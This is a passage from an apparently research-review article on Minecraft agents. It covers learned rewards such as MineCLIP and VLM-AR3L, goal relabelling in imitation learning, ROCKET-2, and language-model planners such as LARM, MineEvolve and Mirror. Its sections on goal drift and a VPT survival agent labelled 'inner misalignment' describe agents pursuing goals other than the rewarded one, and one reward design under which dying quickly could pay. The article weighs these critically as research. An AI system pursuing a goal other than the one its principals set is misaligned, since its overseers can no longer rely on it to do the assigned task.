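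LS-Imagine sheared a sheep in 54.3% of episodes, compared with 25.1% for DreamerV3, a strong general-purpose learning method. For harvesting logs, the figures were 80.6% and 53.3%. Success here means completing the task in the game, so these results don't have the circularity of the creative tasks. The gains come partly from the agent also using its maps to imagine jumping ahead to a distant target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks whose reward is more complex than approaching an object, and that the maps may fail in scenes unlike MineCLIP's training data.

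Some researchers use MineCLIP for other purposes or replace it. *FOUNDER* (2025) uses MineCLIP's reward as a baseline, and *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) uses MineCLIP only to extract features from images. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) replaces MineCLIP with dense rewards designed by a language model.

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced MineCLIP with general vision-language models. They first tested how well various models could tell which of two game images was closer to the goal. On 100 pairs per task, MineCLIP was right 45% of the time for fighting a spider, 56% for milking, 55% for shearing and 39% for hunting a cow. Random guessing would average 50%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 76–82% of the time. The comparison may be unfair to MineCLIP, which was trained on video clips rather than single images.

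VLM-AR3L uses a vision-language model's choices to train two rewards. One scores the current image by itself. The other compares it with an image from a few steps earlier and gives 1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear step back and 0 otherwise. An agent that stands still and keeps looking at the same thing gets nothing from the second reward, though it can still get the first. The table gives success rates in per cent, each based on only 15 episodes.

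| Task | Success reward only | MineCLIP | Hand-written dense reward | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 84 | 11 | 99 | 85 |
| Milk a cow | 37 | 31 | 38 | 95 |
| Shear a sheep | 47 | 20 | 67 | 70 |
| Hunt a cow | 15 | 9 | 58 | 52 |

On all four tasks, the MineCLIP agents did worse than agents given only the success reward. The MineCLIP score may have drawn them away from the task, as generic CLIP seems to have done in 2022. But if they received no reward for finishing, an uninformative score would be enough to explain the result.

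## Minecraft: agents that leave the goal they were given

Many Minecraft agents learn by copying recorded play instead of from rewards. To train one policy for several tasks, researchers use goal-conditioned imitation, in which the policy receives a goal along with its observations. This requires recordings labeled with goals, but players seldom state their goals as they play.

Goal relabelling solves this by looking at what happened later. If a player kills a sheep at the end of a clip, every step before it becomes an example of how to hunt a sheep. Training then lowers the loss

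$$L = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

where a is the player's action, s is the state and g is the outcome the player reached later. That outcome may not be what the player intended. Someone who strolls about for half a minute and hits the first sheep they meet becomes an example of sheep hunting from start to finish.

A more basic problem arises when the scene alone predicts the action. The most that knowing the goal can lower the average loss is

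$$H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s, g)$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the player's action, in bits. Suppose the surroundings settle the action on 95% of steps. On the other 5%, the player turns left or right equally often, depending on the goal. Knowing the goal then saves one bit on one step in twenty, or 0.05 bits per step. A policy that ignores the goal does almost as well in training, but it goes the wrong way half the time when the choice matters.

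### Hunting whatever is nearby

*Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* measured this problem on MineDojo. The demonstrations came from VPT (Video PreTraining), a 2022 model that learned from recordings of people playing and takes no instructions. The researchers let VPT play, kept every episode in which it happened to complete one of their tasks, and labelled the episode with that task.

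In the "Plains" test, the agent had to harvest oak wood or hunt a sheep, a cow or a pig. All four tasks take place on the same kind of grassland, so the agent can't tell from the scenery which one to do and has to use the instruction. But walking and looking around are much the same for every task, the target is often out of view, and the animals wander.

Besides success, the researchers measured precision, which is the number of times the agent achieved the specified goal divided by the total number of goals it completed in the episode. If an agent is told to hunt a sheep and kills a cow, a pig and then a sheep, its precision is one-third. The table gives both measures as percentages. "Flat" is a level world full of animals, and "Forest" has 13 hunting and gathering tasks.

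| Policy | Plains: success / precision | Flat: success / precision | Forest: success / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloned policy | 25 / 23 | 18 / 14 | 15 / 13 |
| With distance prediction | 31 / 22 | 31 / 28 | 18 / 15 |
| With goal-sensitive network | 32 / 43 | 36 / 36 | 19 / 17 |
| With both | 55 / 70 | 57 / 50 | 30 / 29 |

The researchers also trained a policy with no goal input. In Plains, it had a success rate of 25% and a precision of 26%, so the ordinary policy followed its goals no better than one that had none. The policy without goals chopped wood in 44% of episodes and killed a pig in 11%, probably because trees are more common than animals.

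The instruction seems to have had little influence on the ordinary agent from the start, although someone watching it walk past a sheep to chop a tree might say it had drifted from its goal.

The goal-sensitive network mixes the goal into the layers that process the image, so the visual features already depend on what the agent has to find. The second addition predicts h, the number of steps left until the agent reaches the goal. The recordings supply the right answer because they show when VPT got there. During play, the policy receives a slightly smaller number,

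$$\hat h = \max(\tilde h - c,\ 0)$$

where h̃ is the prediction and c is a small constant. This encourages the actions of a player who is closer to finishing. Subtracting too much makes performance worse, perhaps because no player could finish so quickly.

In Plains, the two additions raised success by 7 and 6 points separately but by 30 points together. Distance prediction alone left precision at about the level of chance. It became useful only with the goal-sensitive network, perhaps because a network that doesn't connect the word "sheep" with the sheep in front of it can't estimate how far away its goal is. Adding memory to the full agent raised success to 65%, but an agent with memory and no distance prediction reached only 39%.

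Even ordinary policies trained on a single hunting task reached only 45% precision for one animal and 55% for the other. They had only one goal to learn, so their errors apparently came from learning to attack animals in general, rather than from ignoring the instruction. The full method raised precision to 75% on both tasks.

An agent trained in Plains also did surprisingly well in the flat world, where it met wolves and other unfamiliar animals. Its success rate of 58% was slightly below the 63% of an agent trained there, but its precision was 83%, compared with 49%. The agent trained in the flat world may have been less precise because it had learned to hunt many more kinds of animal, and so had more ways to do the wrong task.

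### Pointing at the right sheep

VPT has no goal input, so it can't depart from an assigned goal. STEVE-1, a 2023 agent fine-tuned from VPT, accepts short text instructions. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested STEVE-1 in 11 worlds. The agent entered a cave in 45% of attempts when told to find one, and it never managed to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. The paper reports that agents of this kind struggled to follow the task descriptions.

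Words are also an awkward way to specify which of two sheep the agent should hunt. *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lets a person mark the target in an image instead. Its agent, ROCKET-2, receives the image, the outline of the target and the type of interaction, such as "break" or "kill". The image may come from a different position than the agent's camera, so the agent has to work out where the marked object is from its own point of view.

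Cai and colleagues made the training data by relabelling recordings of human players:

1. They found each moment when a player interacted with an object and outlined that object.
2. A tracking model followed the object backwards through the recording, until it reached an earlier interaction or a length limit.
3. Any frame in which the object was visible could then serve as the goal image for the whole clip.

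Cai and colleagues tested ROCKET-2 and earlier agents on 12 tasks with strict rules about location. For example, if the task is to hunt the sheep in the right-hand pen, killing one in the left-hand pen counts as a failure. STEVE-1 and GROOT-1, which receives its goal as a short video, each succeeded less than 20% of the time on most of these tasks. They attribute the low success rates mainly to instructions that give too little information about location.

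Imitation alone was not enough for ROCKET-2 either. The researchers also trained it to predict whether the target is visible in the current image and where the target's centre is. The table shows its success rate in per cent as they added each prediction.

| Training objective | Reach a house | Mine an emerald | Open the left chest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's actions only | 52 | 78 | 65 | 65 |
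| Also target visibility | 63 | 83 | 68 | 71 |
| Also target position | 85 | 97 | 100 | 94 |

The chest task shows most clearly that the first version didn't reliably identify its target. If there are two chests, an agent that always opens one at random will be right half the time, so 65% isn't much evidence that the first version understood which chest the person had marked. The recordings contained the necessary information, but the agent learned to use it reliably only when training directly required it to predict where the target was. Distance prediction had a similar effect in the 2023 agent. However, the ROCKET-2 results don't separate cases where the agent went to the wrong target from cases where it reached no target.

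These tests also provide little evidence about drift over time. In the main benchmark, the researchers could replace the goal image at fixed intervals, such as every 90 steps (about 4.5 seconds at normal game speed), so an agent that gradually lost track of its target would get frequent reminders.

### The survival agent

Another team fine-tuned VPT by reinforcement learning and interpreted some of its failures as inner misalignment, meaning that the agent had acquired a goal different from the one it was rewarded for. Inner misalignment in this sense is close to goal misgeneralisation, but the evidence here fits simpler explanations.

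In the most successful of their three experiments, the researchers trained an agent to survive and explore. It earned 2 points for each new four-by-four patch of ground and 100 for each new biome, or type of terrain. It lost 2 for each point of damage and 300 for dying. Because agents tend to die at night and restart in daylight, they began 70% of episodes at night to balance the training. The agent learned to explore while avoiding monsters, falls and drowning.

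Staying alive earned only 0.0002 points per step. At 20 steps per second, an hour of survival was worth

$$0.0002 \times 72{,}000 = 14.4$$

points, or about as much as seven new patches of ground. An agent that kept exploring when it could have built a shelter would therefore be doing what the reward encouraged.

In the second experiment, the agent earned points only for collecting items, with more for rare ones. The researchers hoped it would learn to stay alive, because a dead agent collects nothing. It gathered items well but kept dying of hunger or from dangers at night. The agent was doing what it was rewarded for but failed to learn that staying alive would help, so this isn't good evidence of a hidden goal. The first experiment penalised damage and death directly, and that agent did learn to avoid them, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

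The third experiment comes closest to supporting the researchers' label. They tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword in five phases, rewarding it at each phase for the materials needed. The agent either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random. The researchers suggest that it was still pursuing goals from its earlier training.

The shaped reward subtracted 0.1 at every game step and 50 for dying, so 500 steps (25 seconds) carried the same penalty as dying. If death ended the episode and training gave nearly full weight to later penalties, an agent with no prospect of finding materials would do best to die quickly. But the researchers don't describe an agent that sought death, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the behavior they observed.

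Too little training explains it better. Each phase lasted 10,000 game steps, with ten copies of the game running at once. Even if each copy ran for all 10,000 steps, the agent got about 83 minutes of play in total per phase. VPT's original reinforcement learning used about 230,000 hours, according to Ryu and colleagues. The training also penalised changes from the previous policy, which would preserve old behaviour. This penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers tried a wide range of strengths without success. But an agent that rarely reaches a reward has little to learn from at any strength.

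The agent's earlier training rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe, which allows a better test of whether it retained that goal. Researchers could give it a crafting table, three iron ingots and two sticks, enough to make either an iron sword or an iron pickaxe. If the agent kept making the pickaxe, and searched for the ingots when someone hid them in a chest, it would be pursuing the old goal flexibly. If it repeated familiar movements that no longer helped, that would suggest a habit instead.

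### When a crafting chain breaks

Making an iron pickaxe takes many steps. The player turns logs into planks, makes sticks and a crafting table from planks, and uses these to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The player then uses stone to make a better pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and a furnace to smelt the ore. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe or better. Because each step depends on earlier ones, missing one early item blocks every step after it.

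Many agents leave these steps to a language model, which names one subgoal at a time for a separate controller to carry out. The language model can disrupt this sequence by getting a recipe wrong. In *LARM*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models what else a player with only cobblestone needs to make a stone pickaxe. The right answer is two sticks, or the planks to make them. Llama3-8B, a small language model, answered "a stick". An even smaller model listed items including leaves, dirt, a pillar and a sword.

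If a planner used an incorrect recipe for a pickaxe and sent its agent to collect leaves, the planner would still be pursuing the pickaxe, even though the agent would appear to have abandoned its task.

False beliefs can also enter through the reward. Li and colleagues trained their agent using a language model to judge whether each action was correct and whether its outcome helped. They compared several versions on MineDojo, with 30 trials per item. The table gives success rates in per cent.

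| Source of reward | Stick | Wooden sword | Stone sword | Iron sword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 20 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Game and small referee | 30 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Game and large referee, judging outcome only | 80 | 53 | 20 | 7 |
| Game and large referee, judging action and outcome | 93 | 70 | 40 | 27 |

The small referee often gave the wrong reward because it lacked knowledge of Minecraft. The third version penalised the agent for sensibly looking for a tree but not finding one, which could teach the agent to stop searching. The last version gave a small positive reward in such cases.

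### How far the planners get

With current language models, wrong recipes may no longer be the main obstacle. *MineEvolve* (2026) compares several planning systems on 70 tasks from MCU, a Minecraft test suite. In DEPS (2023), a language model explains what went wrong and chooses the next subgoal. JARVIS-1 (2024) mainly looks up earlier successes in similar situations. MineEvolve stores lessons from both successes and failures. In this comparison, all three used STEVE-1 as the controller, and episodes normally began with an empty inventory.

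The table gives success in per cent by type of item, with GPT-5.5 as the planner. The first column shows STEVE-1 without a planner.

| Items | STEVE-1 alone | DEPS | JARVIS-1 | MineEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 25.6 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Stone | 18.7 | 72.4 | 90.3 | 94.8 |
| Iron | 2.5 | 20.3 | 38.4 | 60.1 |
| Redstone devices | 0.0 | 11.8 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| Armour | 0.0 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 29.0 |
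| Diamond | 0.0 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 18.9 |
| Gold | 0.0 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 16.7 |

Success falls steeply after stone, but this would happen even without compounding errors because later items need more steps and rarer materials. Factors other than depth also matter. The researchers classify the gold tasks as easy, but MineEvolve did worse on them than on diamond tasks.

Changing the language model made much less difference than changing the system around it. With DEPS, replacing Qwen3.5-Flash with GPT-5.5 raised average success over all 70 tasks from 28.9% to 31.7%. Keeping GPT-5.5 as the planner but replacing DEPS with MineEvolve raised it further, to 54.9%. This fits the researchers' view that failures often come from execution, for example when the agent gets stuck behind a bank of earth or tries to make an item without a crafting table.

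### Repairing the plan

When something goes wrong, *MineEvolve* keeps the steps the agent has completed and rewrites only the rest of the plan. In one episode, the agent kept walking into a block of dirt on its way to a tree. The system added a step to break the dirt, then continued with the original plan. In another, crafting failed because the recipe needed a table, so the system stored the rule that the agent must place one first.

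Repair begins after repeated failures or when the agent seems to be stuck. To detect the second case, the system calculates a progress score for each subgoal:

$$p = \lambda_x \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon_x + \mathrm{Var}(x)} + \lambda_v \frac{|\Delta v|}{\epsilon_v + |\Delta v|} + \lambda_g\, p_{\text{goal}}$$

Here Var(x) measures how widely the agent moved, |Δv| is the total change in its inventory, and p_goal is progress on the specific task, such as smelting. The λ values are weights, and the ε values control how quickly the first two terms level off. If the score for an unfinished subgoal is below a threshold, the system treats the agent as stuck.

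This detects an agent stuck against a bank of earth, but it could miss goal drift. If an agent sent to find iron wanders across a meadow picking flowers, its movement and growing inventory both raise its score, so it may not count as stuck. Repeated failures would still trigger a repair eventually, but only after the agent had wasted time. A score that counted only the items needed for the current goal would detect the drift sooner.

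Agents succeed more often when the feedback is more detailed. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner, average success on the iron, redstone, diamond and armour tasks was 27.1% when the system recorded only whether each step had succeeded, and 30.0% when a language model summarised what happened. It rose to 37.1% when the system recorded specific facts, such as the type of failure and what had changed in the inventory.

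The agent also learns from experience without any change to the language model's weights. On held-out tasks of these four kinds, its success rate rose from 25.1% with no stored lessons to 35.0% after 400 episodes of practice. Free-form written reflections raised it only to 29.6%.

In another experiment on the diamond tasks, an agent without stored lessons succeeded 2.9% of the time. Practice on diamond tasks alone raised this to 13.9%, practice on easier items alone raised it to 16.4%, and a mix of the two raised it to 17.6%. Practice on easier items probably helped more than practice on diamond tasks because most attempts at a diamond fail long before the agent is ready to mine one, so lessons about wood, stone and iron are more useful. This experiment used a separate set-up from the previous one, where an agent without stored lessons succeeded at 9.0% of diamond tasks.

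### Letting the agent drop its goal

Ryu and colleagues divide the work differently in their agent, Mirror. A video model receives the current subgoal in words and generates a short video of what should happen next. A second network infers which key presses and mouse movements would produce that video. Because this network never receives the goal, it can't learn to ignore it. If the agent pursues the wrong thing, researchers can check the generated video to see whether the plan was already wrong.

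The test used ten written instructions, such as "chop down the tree", in two unfamiliar worlds. The agent succeeded 71% of the time when the second network had learned from human players' actions, compared with 3% for a cloned policy that received the instruction directly.

For the long task of finding a diamond, a simple program chooses the subgoal. It works backwards from the diamond through the recipes until it finds something the agent lacks and can get next. Because it rechecks the inventory each time, it can return to an earlier step if the agent loses an item, whereas the BEHAVIOR winner's stage tracker could get stuck on a wrong stage. The inventory doesn't show whether a crafting table is nearby, so the program has the agent place a table every time it needs one and pick it up afterwards.

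The program also controls how strongly the subgoal influences the video model. The setting is normally 7, but when the agent gets hurt, the program lowers it to 0.01 for 1.5 seconds per point of health lost. The video model then does what human players usually do when hurt, such as fighting or running away.

An agent that stops chopping wood to escape a zombie is right to leave its subgoal, but a measure of goal drift that counted every departure would penalise it. A more useful measure would check whether the agent goes back to chopping once the zombie is gone.

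Mirror found a diamond in 5.5% of 128 hour-long episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4, the previous best agent of its kind. A version that learned its controls entirely through its own play, without human actions or rewards, made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of episodes and an iron one in 15.6%, but found no diamonds.

### Why the scores don't compare

A diamond success rate of 5.5% may look poor next to some older results. The difference lies largely in what counts as an action.

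| Agent | What the agent controls | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARM | Ready-made commands in Mineflayer | Diamond sword | 93% |
| MineEvolve | Subgoals for STEVE-1, with inventory and position data | Average of seven diamond tasks | 19% |
| Mirror | Full keyboard and mouse | Find a diamond | 5.5% |
| LARM | Learned skills in MineDojo | Iron sword | 27% |

Mineflayer is a programming tool for Minecraft that provides commands such as "harvest a log" or "find the nearest stone". Li and colleagues tested the same method with these commands and in MineDojo, where the agent relied on skills learned by reinforcement learning. The agent made an iron sword in all 30 trials with Mineflayer but in only 27% of trials in MineDojo, even though agents usually start with some tools in MineDojo and none in Mineflayer. Since the method could learn the chain of steps when the commands worked reliably,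 most of the gap probably comes from carrying out the steps.

MineDojo results also come from different test conditions. The 2023 goal-sensitive agent chose among 42 actions and had at most 600 steps, about 30 seconds at normal game speed, to find one animal or resource. Mirror had an hour, respawned whenever it died, and chose among more than 4,000 key combinations while also moving the mouse. Other agents play an easier version of the game. Dreamer 3, for example, had simplified crafting and faster mining.

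The interface also limits which failures can occur. A Mineflayer agent that harvests logs by calling a command can choose the wrong command, but it can't set off towards a tree and attack a cow on the way. To measure how often agents leave their goals like this, researchers need both a record of everything the agent completes and an interface that lets the policy control its own movements.
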